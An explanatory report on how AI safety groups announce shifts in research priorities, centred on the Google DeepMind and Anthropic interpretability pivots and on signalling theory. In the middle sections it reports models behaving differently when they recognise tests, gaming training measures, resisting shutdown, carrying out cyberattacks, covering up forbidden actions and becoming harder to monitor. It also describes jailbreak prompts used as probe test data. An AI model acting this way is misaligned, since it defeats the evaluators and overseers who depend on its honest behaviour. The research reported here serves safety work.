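# Announcing changes in AI safety research priorities: benefits, costs and effects on the field

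## What is a change of research priorities, and what makes an announcement informative?

AI safety research is technical and policy work intended to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. A few companies, non-profit institutes, university groups and government bodies do most of it, and a handful of philanthropic funders pay for much of the work outside the companies. Each organisation divides its staff, money and computing power among research agendas. A research agenda is a line of work in which one or more teams share a goal and methods. One example is interpretability, in which researchers try to understand AI models by examining their internal workings.

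Organisations revise their research priorities as results come in and AI systems change. When one does, it can tell others early, late or not at all. The choice matters to outsiders because many plan their own work around what large employers and funders are doing.

A change of priorities is a lasting move of people, money or computing power from one research agenda to another. Several other events look much the same from outside. Suppose a laboratory has twelve researchers who train AI models to report their own mistakes.

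- Change of priorities: the laboratory moves nine of the twelve, with their computing budget, to software that monitors AI agents, and has no plan to move them back.
- Negative result: the team publishes an experiment in which the models still hid most of their mistakes. All twelve carry on with different training data.
- New project: the laboratory hires four more people to build monitoring software. The twelve stay where they are.
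- Reorganisation: the twelve get a new manager and a new team name, and continue the same experiments.
- Broken promise: the laboratory had promised a university that it would pay for a shared dataset until 2028, and stops paying in 2027.

A negative result often prompts a change of priorities, but a laboratory can also leave an agenda that is going well because another looks more urgent. Most changes break no promise, since the organisation had at most described what it expected to do. An agenda's share of staff can fall without a change of priorities as defined here. If a laboratory grows from 20 people to 60 while the agenda's team stays at 12, the share falls from 60% to 20% although nobody has moved. An outsider who compares shares would probably still report a change.

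Deciding whether a change is "lasting" also takes judgement. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds AI safety work, is not accepting applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated directory of funders. Applicants cannot yet know whether this pause will become permanent.

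An announcement is a public statement by the organisation itself that its priorities have changed or will change. Google DeepMind made one when it said it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. A newspaper report is not an announcement, even if it is accurate, and neither is a departing researcher's public letter. A silent change is a change of priorities that the organisation does not announce, so outsiders must infer it or hear of it privately.

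### Who acts on the news

Collaborators may depend on a laboratory for access to its models, co-authors or shared code. When they hear that its priorities have changed, they decide whether to start the next joint project, finish the current one alone or drop it. Few can continue the work elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, observes in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study state-of-the-art models.

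Job seekers and students decide which team to join and what to learn, and a doctoral student may be committed to that choice for years. Student demand also affects what their teachers study. Transformer quotes the researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who wrote in 2024 that the need for advisers had pushed some academics who study language processing towards mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a model's computations step by step. News about an employer's attitude to safety may also influence job seekers. In 2024 the researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI for its rival Anthropic, amid a run of resignations over safety. Fortune (2024) took this as a hint that a demonstrated commitment to safety could become a factor in hiring. That inference was based on a few prominent people, so it is weak evidence of how most job seekers choose.

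When a large laboratory leaves a research agenda, funders have to decide whether to keep supporting that work. If the laboratory left because the methods failed, outside grants should perhaps stop too. If it left because it had more urgent work, the agenda may need grants more than before. Funders therefore need to know why the laboratory left. Other laboratories also need to know, so they can decide whether to copy the move, fill the gap or recruit the people who have lost their team.

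Governments decide which tests to run themselves, whom to hire and what to require by law. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI. It expected that the information these companies voluntarily share with the US government would fall short as they had more to lose by being open. An agency that relies on a company's own safety research has an interest in knowing when that research stops, but may lack the staff to notice on its own.

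### A small field with few employers and funders

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time posts, 600 of them technical and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400. Six employers account for about 210 of the technical posts, or roughly a third: the UK AI Security Institute (50), Anthropic (40), the model evaluator METR (31), Google DeepMind (30), Apart Research (30) and the interpretability company Goodfire (29).

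These figures are informed guesses from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and those for the large laboratories may well be too low. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, puts the count at roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. About 200 of the 373 work at OpenAI, where the 2025 analysis had found 15 technical posts. Most of that gap probably comes from different ideas of what counts as safety work, but both counts are small.

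One employer can account for a far larger share of a single agenda than of the whole field. The organisations that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* classes under interpretability have about 122 posts between them, 40 of them at Anthropic. The classification is crude because each organisation gets only one category, so the 122 posts exclude Google DeepMind's interpretability team and include Anthropic staff who do other work. The analysis counts 18 posts, past and present, in a smaller agenda called agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to pursue goals. Ten of these were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is listed as closing in 2024 among technical organisations and as new that year among advocacy organisations. If the figures are roughly right, the institute's move from technical research to advocacy removed more than half of the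 agenda's paid researchers.

Money comes from even fewer places. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, about 72% of the total across the funders in Manifund's main table. It is expected to give $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to about 54% of a much larger total as the OpenAI Foundation ($250 million) and Longview Philanthropy ($200 million) expand. These totals count some money twice because funders also give to one another. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a single grant of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, which is work to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Ten of the other twelve funders in Manifund's table expect to give less than that in all of 2026.

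According to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, funders and researchers also live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, where a small number of ideas can come to dominate. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, blames the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. That is a critic's opinion, but it is plausible given how few employers and funders there are.

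### Signals, costly signals and cheap talk

Outsiders cannot see what an organisation's leaders intend, so they rely on signals, which are observable acts or statements that people use to infer something they cannot see directly. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when such inferences are sound. He imagined an employer who can see how much education applicants have but cannot tell how productive they are before hiring them.

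In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. Education up to level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold *y*\* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers will not study if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. More productive workers will study if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. If *y*\* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers study. The employer is then right to believe that educated workers are more productive, even though education has added nothing to their productivity. If education cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing.

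A costly signal is one that is believable because anyone for whom it was untrue would lose too much by sending it. It is not enough that the sender loses a lot. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines the term more loosely in its work on AI policy, as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or financial harm if they back down.

Cheap talk is a statement that requires no sacrifice and binds nobody, but it can still inform people. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes Sally, who knows her own ability, and Rayco, a company that must give her either a demanding job or an easy one. If Sally would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays more, Rayco learns nothing from what she says. If she would like to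 exaggerate only a little, her statement can still give Rayco some information, provided it is vague. A practical test for the listener is to ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

Whether a statement passes this test can depend on its audience. A laboratory that tells fellow researchers a method has failed usually gains little by misleading them, unless it hopes to steer a competitor away from something promising. A laboratory that tells a government safety remains its top priority would like to be believed whether or not the statement is true. Two laboratories that want to avoid duplicating each other's work share that interest, but both may prefer the same agenda. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) analysed firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, and showed that talk achieves some coordination, but never complete coordination if interests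 conflict even slightly.

Spence deliberately modelled job seekers, who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. But a large AI laboratory addresses the same readers repeatedly, so a misleading statement may later damage its reputation.

### A blog post, a moved budget and a closed team

A blog post costs almost nothing to publish, so a post about a change of priorities is mostly cheap talk. But it can give reasons, dates and details of what will continue. It also matters who approved the post. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. A post becomes a more costly signal if it contains a public commitment that others can check, a mechanism CSET calls tying hands.

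Moving a budget comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, because an organisation that still valued its old agenda would lose a lot by taking the money away, while one that had given up on it would lose little. But a budget change can only be a signal if outsiders see it, and they seldom see a company's internal budget, so they rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI, a research group, read job postings and concluded from seven robotics roles at OpenAI and nine at Google DeepMind that both were betting on robotics. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses the laboratories' publications, but warns that what it measures has only a doubtful connection to the quantity of interest. Charitable funders are easier to follow because many publish their grants, though Manifund found that Coefficient Giving's public database omitted the $160 million grant to Resolution.

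Closing a team is visible and hard to reverse, because people leave and take their skills with them. An organisation that meant to continue the work in the same form would be unlikely to close the team just to mislead outsiders, since it would lose staff it needed. Closure is therefore good evidence that the work has ended in its old form, but poor evidence about much else. The cause may be a failed method, a quarrel or a shortage of money, and the work may continue in another department. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists safety at Meta as "integrated into" capabilities research. Under that arrangement, counting safety teams reveals little about how much safety work is being done. Outsiders learn most when a post explains the reasons for a change and the organisation visibly moves people or money to match.

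### How a change becomes known

Some organisations announce a change in advance. In August 2026 EA Funds, a charitable grantmaker, announced that its Long-Term Future Fund was closing and a new Transformative AI Fund would replace it. The notice also covered the remaining money, so applicants could plan. Manifund reports that about $2.8 million was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, mostly through another grant platform.

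Others announce a change after making it. Coefficient Giving's September 2026 post describes eighteen months of larger grants and faster decisions. It also gives an expected total for the year, and many announcements mix results with forecasts in this way. An announcement after the fact can report what the organisation did, but it comes too late for anyone who made plans in the meantime.

A third route is through departures or the press, as with the resignations from OpenAI in 2024. People who leave have inside knowledge, but they choose what to disclose, and a reader may struggle to distinguish a change of priorities from a disagreement with management. The change remains silent, even after press coverage, unless the organisation makes its own statement.

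Finally, an organisation may change its priorities without announcing it. Arb Research recorded in 2025 that OpenAI had no public alignment agenda and had named no successor to Superalignment, its former team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. The Navigation Fund, a foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that the pledge was no longer on the foundation's website and that the money seemed not to have materialised. Outsiders cannot tell whether the foundation changed its priorities, broke a promise or never got started. A missing page can also mean very little. The old web address of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme is dead too, but the programme continues under a new name.

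## What did the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic announce?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic published three announcements of changed priorities and gave their reasons. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it was cutting back its work on one tool. In December 2025, it described a move away from the goal that the tool had served, reverse-engineering a model completely. Anthropic's team reported a similar move in December 2026.

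### March 2025: less work on sparse autoencoders

The tool was the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers but seldom read them directly, because each one may help to represent many concepts. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the list as a mixture of a few components out of many thousands. In symbols, it approximates the activations *x* as

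*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* measures how strongly that component is present. For any text, almost all the *f*s are zero. Researchers hoped each component would stand for one concept that a person could name.

In March 2025, eight researchers at Google DeepMind, including Smith, Rajamanoharan and the team's leader, Neel Nanda, explained why they had come to doubt this. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so researchers can't check an SAE against one. The components had far more structure than chance would produce, but many had no clear explanation, and weak activations often looked meaningless. Some components for a general concept also failed to respond to cases that a more specific component had taken over, a fault known as feature absorption. The researchers were no longer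 sure that "true concepts" existed.

An imperfect tool might still help people find out why a model had misbehaved, so the researchers tested SAEs on a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard safety problems, they should already make something possible that simpler methods did not, or at least come close to matching them. The task had to have an objective score, matter to other people and give SAEs a plausible advantage.

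They chose to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to a chat model. Some prompts contained a jailbreak, text designed to get round a model's safety training. They compared SAE probes with linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total passes a threshold. An SAE probe does the same kind of calculation using only the strengths of a few chosen components.

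The argument for SAEs was that a linear probe uses thousands of numbers and can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. If the harmful examples often end in a bracket and the harmless ones do not, the probe might partly learn to detect brackets, and then miss harmful prompts without them. A probe limited to a few meaningful components should make fewer such mistakes and therefore work better on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had become less confident in this argument by the time they published.

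They used Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and got their most reliable results from the activations at its twentieth layer. The data were as follows:

- Training set: 4,046 examples, with harmful requests from a collection called HarmBench and harmless ones from another called Alpaca. The researchers added four jailbreaks, including one that asks the model to play a character in a coming-of-age show. They also put harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words.
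- Validation set: 1,014 more examples.
- Unfamiliar set: 3,850 examples from other collections, including prompts that look toxic but are innocent. These came with two jailbreaks that the probes had never met and with new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals or finding synonyms for its key words.

A prompt counted as harmful even if the jailbreak worked and the model complied, so the probes had to detect what the user wanted rather than predict whether the model would refuse.

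Smith and colleagues found that linear probes performed almost perfectly, even on the unfamiliar set. The SAE probes did worse:

- A probe using a single SAE component could not fit even the training set.
- A probe using about 20 components fitted the training set and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but was distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
- Further training of the SAEs on chat data helped, but closed only about half of the gap to the linear probes.
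- A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction of the activations did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one that used the activations themselves.

Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost some of the information about harmful intent that an ordinary linear probe had found in the originals. The experiment could not show why. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, with the linear probe combining many related ones, or it may have the concept and the SAE failed to learn it.

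The comparison was fair in most respects. The team had trained its existing SAEs on general text formatted like user prompts and worried that they had missed whatever is specific to conversation. The researchers trained new SAEs on chat data alone and also adapted the old ones. Both approaches improved the scores, but neither matched a linear probe. One choice slightly disadvantaged SAEs. The researchers used them to find and remove accidental formatting differences between the two sources of training examples, which the linear probes might otherwise have mistakenly relied on. The researchers thought that with more time they could have found the differences another way.

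They concluded that they would give lower priority to fundamental SAE research "for the moment". They planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before they answer, and how a model's internals differ between two versions. They would keep SAEs as one tool among others, particularly for investigating mysterious failures. They speculated that the field had put somewhat too much effort into SAEs, but denied that the technique was useless or that everyone should stop working on it. They named problems on which further SAE work would be valuable and noted that a recent variant, the Matryoshka SAE, had made substantial progress on feature absorption. They could imagine returning to fundamental research if someone made progress on the core faults of SAEs or found an important question that SAEs could answer.

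The researchers also described their probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other groups had reported disappointing results too. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried other forms of probing, Eoin Farrell and colleagues had tried removing knowledge from a model, and Wu and colleagues had tried steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. The successes that included a clear comparison with simpler methods mostly came from narrow or artificial settings, such as recognising a particular kind of computer code. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find a convincing use for them.

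### What did the experiment test?

People soon began publicly discussing whether the experiment in the post had tested what people had hoped SAEs could do. Nanda said there were three original hopes, which were that SAEs might reveal things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and break a model's activations down completely. He still found the first promising. He argued that the probing experiment was relevant to the other two, because a crisp and complete breakdown into concepts ought to have produced a better detector.

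Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, disagreed. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, one that split activations into concepts people could understand and left nothing out, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might do no better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe. He thought the team had tested a different idea, that a classifier works better on new cases if it depends on only a few sensible concepts. He thought this idea could have been right and was grateful for the test, but he saw no strong reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task.

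Marks would have accepted an experiment in which a person examines the components and uses what they learn to decide which to keep. He and his colleagues had done this in their Sparse Feature Circuits project. Their classifier guessed people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They removed the components that seemed to concern gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that a simple method of deleting words from the text had since done well on the same task, which made the result less impressive.

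Nanda replied that the probing work was only one of the reasons he had changed his mind. He also cited several failed attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks, the SAEs' many faults, and the scarcity of successes, which seemed contrived or were confined to discovery. He found it awkward to explain this overall judgement in the same post as the research, and he mentioned that his team disagreed about how much the experiment should count. He still considered it evidence. He would have been satisfied if the SAEs had fallen slightly short, but such a wide gap suggested that they had failed to find the right concepts.

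Marks is right that the result cannot show that a perfect SAE would be useless. But Nanda's team had to decide whether to spend more time on the SAEs that existed. For that decision, it matters a good deal that a familiar method that needs little compute beat those SAEs on a task people care about.

The exchange also addressed whether the disappointing results counted against SAEs alone or against interpretability as a whole. Marks agreed that a fault such as inaccurate reconstruction counts against SAEs in particular. But he thought that when a simple method beats an SAE, this usually means interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people had supposed. He did not count a linear probe as interpretability if it is used only as a classifier and nobody asks what its direction means. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the experiment, agreed with most of this. He had lowered his expectations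 of interpretability more generally and had moved towards other work on model internals and on evaluations. The same evidence could therefore support either dropping SAEs or rethinking the whole interpretability agenda, and in March the team had announced only the former.

Many people had wanted SAEs to provide a complete and accurate inventory of what happens inside a model, and Marks conceded later in the discussion that these people did need to change their minds significantly. He himself had been hoping for safety benefits from rough, partial understanding.

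The argument shows a problem with announcing a decision alongside an experiment. Other researchers can repeat the experiment or find fault with it, because it has datasets, methods and results. The rest of the case for the decision rests on other groups' papers, accumulated frustration and judgements about what else the team could be doing. Readers tend to argue about the part they can check, and may come to treat it as the whole reason, even when the team has written that it was not. Those who find a flaw in the experiment may think the decision was a mistake, while those who find it convincing may abandon SAEs altogether, including for the exploratory work where the team still expected them to be useful.

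A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a team is 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that a method will transform its field. It then sees four disappointing results, each twice as likely if the method will not transform the field as if it will. Each result halves the odds, so confidence falls to 67% (2 to 1) after the first and 20% (1 to 4) after the fourth. If the team publishes one result in detail, a reader who also started at 80% and considers only that result will end up at 67%, and may well wonder why the team is leaving. The calculation assumes that the four results are independent, but results from similar SAEs probably share some causes, so the true fall would be smaller.

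### December 2025: "pragmatic interpretability"

The larger change became public on 1 December 2025 with Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team wrote that over the past year it had given up "the ambitious goal of complete reverse-engineering of neural networks". It now wanted to work directly on problems that stand in the way of a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented this as how his team was "currently thinking" about having an impact.

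Under the new approach, a team starts with a safety goal and looks for a task on today's models that would show progress towards it. Google DeepMind's team called this a proxy task. In its example, researchers want to be able to check whether future models are aligned, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They cannot study future models, so they take a current model that behaves this way and try to suppress the behaviour. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and invent something more complicated only if those fail. The team still explores out of curiosity, but aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a task on which to check the findings.

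A proxy task can mislead researchers. The team gave the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could score very well on a test and still miss real deception. The team therefore advised researchers to keep checking whether success on the task meant progress on the underlying problem.

Changes in AI were part of the reason for the move. Models had begun to show behaviour that researchers previously had to imagine, such as recognising tests or gaming the measures used to train them. Researchers had also learned to train a model with a hidden goal, so they could check their tools on a model whose goal they already knew. The older techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use other software.

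The team was also disappointed by progress towards complete reverse-engineering, including its own. SAEs and similar methods left approximation errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Models can also compensate when researchers disable one of their parts, which makes it harder to tell what that part was doing. The team wanted its work to be useful within about ten years, and thought AGI within two to five years was likely enough to give that period extra weight. It considered its strongest argument to be that the new approach seemed to have more impact.

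The team was harder on its own SAE work than it had been in March. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors". Its researchers had made SAEs more accurate at rebuilding activations from a given number of components, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be or how a smaller error affected its usefulness. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to SAEs, the team felt it had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable. It learned far more once it tried them on practical tasks. This part of the account passes Farrell and Rabin's test for believable cheap talk, because a team has little to gain from exaggerating its own mistakes.

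The post's main example was work at Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them. A group led by Jack Lindsey then looked for a way to weaken this recognition.

The group used a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that goes with a particular property. In the simplest version, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ mainly in that property and subtract one set of activations from the other:

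*v* = *x*(seems to be a test) − *x*(does not seem to be a test)

They then subtract a multiple of *v* from the activations while the model runs. When its awareness of tests was partly suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite the effort the field had put into them.

Google DeepMind's team concluded from this that researchers could repair a broken safety test with a simple method and a very incomplete understanding of the model. The case showed that the original 0% could not be trusted, but the 8% is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour either, because the steering only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested. Changing a model's activations may also cause misbehaviour that would not otherwise occur. The team described telling this apart from the model's ordinary misbehaviour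 as a core difficulty of such work.

The Sonnet 4.5 case illustrates the approach and may have strengthened the team's confidence in it. It cannot have started the team's change of direction, because Anthropic released the model in September 2025, when the change was already well under way. The team also mentioned its own investigation into why models sometimes resist being shut down, in which it looked for a minimal change to the prompt that would stop the behaviour.

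The team could not rule out that complete reverse-engineering would succeed with more time and investment, and did not want people to conclude that such work was useless or should stop. It regarded reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Its recommendation, which came with an invitation to join, was for the marginal researcher, meaning the next person deciding what to work on. The team thought that person would probably do more good on practical safety tasks with modern models. Someone could agree with this and still want a sizeable group to pursue the older goal. The team also made a more contentious claim, that ambitious work should also be judged by its results on practical tasks, a standard that defenders of that work may not accept.

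### December 2026: Anthropic's team turns to nearer problems

Jack Lindsey, whose group had done the work on Sonnet 4.5, also wrote Anthropic's announcement, *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey described the team's traditional aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team had tried to do this by breaking models into components that people could interpret and working out how those components combine to produce behaviour. Over the previous year, it had moved substantially towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study how models think at different levels of abstraction, which need not involve tracing every component.

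One reason for the shift was a worry that AI systems were becoming harder to monitor. Developers commonly check a system by reading its outputs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works less well if the system does more of its reasoning internally. Anthropic had found that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cited OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wanted to improve white-box monitoring, in which researchers inspect a model's activations directly.

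Real incidents had added to the demand. Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation influenced its decision. Lindsey thought interpretability was a natural way to answer these questions, and his team had recently put a lot of work into doing so. The team also wanted to predict how training would later affect a model's alignment.

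The old goal had also proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into ordinary text was proving easier. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools on deployed models, but Lindsey cautioned that the monitors were not yet reliable enough to be a main defence. The team is continuing some longer-term work on the basic science of how models think and how they generalise, meaning how they apply what they have learned in one setting to another.

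Lindsey put more weight than the earlier posts on new demands from safety work. Google DeepMind's team had started from a tool that disappointed it and gone on to question the goal. Lindsey links to Anthropic's system card, a published report on a model's abilities and risks, and to its accounts of particular incidents. These are good evidence that the problems exist, but weaker evidence that interpretability is the best way to deal with them, since better training, tighter restrictions on what agents can do, or other kinds of monitoring might also help.

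Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, weeks before the announcement, so its test results could not have influenced decisions the team made the previous winter or spring, although the team may have been worried about the same trend by then. As in the Google DeepMind posts, the evidence readers can examine is only part of what led to the decision, and some of it arrived after the change had begun.

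### The announcements came after the change

Both December posts describe changes that took place "over the past year". Taken literally, this means Google DeepMind's change began around the end of 2024 and Anthropic's around the end of 2025. Each team may have begun its change up to twelve months before fully explaining it in public.

The March 2025 post was more prompt. Smith and colleagues wrote in the present tense that they were giving SAE research lower priority, and they named the areas they intended to turn to. Attentive readers could also see early signs of the larger change, because the researchers doubted whether a model contains a set of "true concepts" and argued that a partial understanding might be good enough. But they announced only a reduction in one kind of research, for the time being. A student who chose a thesis topic that summer could reasonably have concluded that the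 team still wanted to reverse-engineer models completely and was looking for a better tool.

Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 was also a sign of a shift, since it was the kind of applied safety research that Lindsey later described as a priority. But an outsider would have had to guess whether it was a single project or the start of a lasting change.

"Over the past year" can describe two kinds of change. A team may decide on a new direction in January, reassign its people by March and explain itself in December, in which case it could have told others much sooner. Or its members may choose one practical project after another and realise only in the autumn that they have stopped working towards the old goal, in which case there was no clear decision to announce in January. Google DeepMind's change was probably a mix of both. The team made a definite decision about SAEs by March, but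 it also wrote that it thinks about strategy only every so often and does not work out each project from first principles.

Because both teams waited, they could report experience as well as intentions. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team could write that its new approach had "already shown itself to be more promising" and cite a case, unavailable in January, in which a similar approach had rescued a safety test.

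## Why do some teams announce a change while others stay silent?

Neither interpretability team had to explain its change of direction. Each could have kept publishing and let readers infer the change from its papers. Announcing a change can help or harm an organisation, but few have written down how they weighed the choice, and those that stay silent seldom explain why. Accounts of their motives therefore rest partly on organisations' own statements and partly on conjecture.

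### What an announcement may bring or cost

Recruitment is the best-documented gain from announcing a change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the danger from AI systems smarter than people, introduced new research directions in its *2018 Update* (2018). The update closed with a long appeal to software engineers, including notes on salaries and whom to contact. Another documented motive is influence. The AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, wrote in *Our Research Agenda* that it was publishing to galvanise other research organisations, encourage funding and hear from possible collaborators.

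Researchers can also earn credit for a negative result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match or beat SAEs, and a leading machine-learning conference published it. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of Google DeepMind's team co-wrote the paper. Teams may announce a change of priorities because they hope for such credit, or for fewer requests to maintain old software or supervise students on an agenda they have left, but both motives are conjecture.

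The risks are harder to document. Some teams probably keep quiet because an announcement may amount to admitting failure, but they are unlikely to publish that motive. An announcement may also worry funders and staff. In December 2020, while it was looking for a new plan, MIRI held no formal winter fundraiser and wrote that it would make its case to donors once its plans were "more solid". This suggests that an organisation between plans may be reluctant to ask for money, but it doesn't show that donors were leaving.

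An announcement may also help competitors. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) gives the example of a drinks company that reveals a secret recipe to its rivals by listing the ingredients. A laboratory that explains why a method failed could similarly save a rival months of work, though the idea that this risk has kept any safety team quiet is conjecture.

An organisation that announces a change may also face embarrassment if it later has to reverse it. MIRI wrote in 2018 that none of its staff expected the new research "to die soon", and two years later its leaders gave up on most of it. Fear of such embarrassment may keep other organisations silent, but this is a guess.

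### If silence is bad news

In 1981 two economists argued that staying silent should rarely work. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples are in the box, and buyers know that he knows. He can reveal as little as he likes, but he cannot lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale.

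Suppose a seller says his box holds at least six items. If it held seven, he could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to give the true number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

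The same reasoning applies to research teams. Suppose every team has rated its agenda from 0 (worthless) to 100 (a great success), with the ratings spread evenly. Each team wants readers to think well of its agenda.

1. Readers start by assuming that a silent team has an average verdict, 50. Every team with a verdict above 50 gains by speaking.
2. Only teams with verdicts from 0 to 50 are still silent, and their average is 25. Readers lower their estimate to 25, so teams between 25 and 50 now gain by speaking.
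3. The remaining silent teams average 12.5, so those above 12.5 speak too.

This continues until only a team with a verdict of 0 has no reason to speak. Economists call the process unravelling.

The argument holds only under strong conditions. Announcing must take no money or effort, readers must be able to check what they hear, and they must know that the team has something to reveal. Grossman illustrated the difficulty of meeting the second condition with a doctor who would need years to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers to a patient, but whose claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" would be too vague to check. A team's opinion of several years' work on a research agenda has some of both problems, so readers cannot check it as easily as they can rerun an experiment.

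### If there may be nothing to report

The third condition often fails as well. A team may be silent about an agenda because it is still running experiments, or because nobody has evaluated the agenda as a whole. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why company managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price but not change the firm's future earnings. One answer, which Kartik and colleagues build into their own model, is that a manager with no information cannot prove he has none, so an informed manager can stay silent and outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

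To see what this does to the research example, suppose that half the teams have reached no verdict. Readers have no reason to think these teams' agendas better or worse than average, so they would value them at 50. The other half have verdicts spread evenly from 0 to 100, as before. Call the lowest verdict that a team will disclose *s*. Using the formula in Kartik and colleagues, a reader who meets a silent team should estimate its agenda at

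[½ × 50 + ½ × (*s*/100) × (*s*/2)] ÷ [½ + ½ × (*s*/100)]

The top line adds up the teams with no verdict, valued at 50, and the teams hiding a verdict below *s*, whose average is *s*/2. The bottom line is the share of all teams that are silent. A team whose verdict is exactly *s* should be indifferent between speaking and silence, so the whole expression must equal *s*. That simplifies to

*s*² + 200*s* − 10,000 = 0

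which gives *s* ≈ 41.4. Teams with verdicts below about 41 stay silent, and the rest speak.

Of 1,000 teams, 500 have no verdict and about 207 have a verdict below 41.4. These low verdicts average 20.7. Both groups stay silent, and the average over all 707 teams is 41.4, which is what readers assume about them. The 207 teams hiding bad news make up about 29% of the silent teams.

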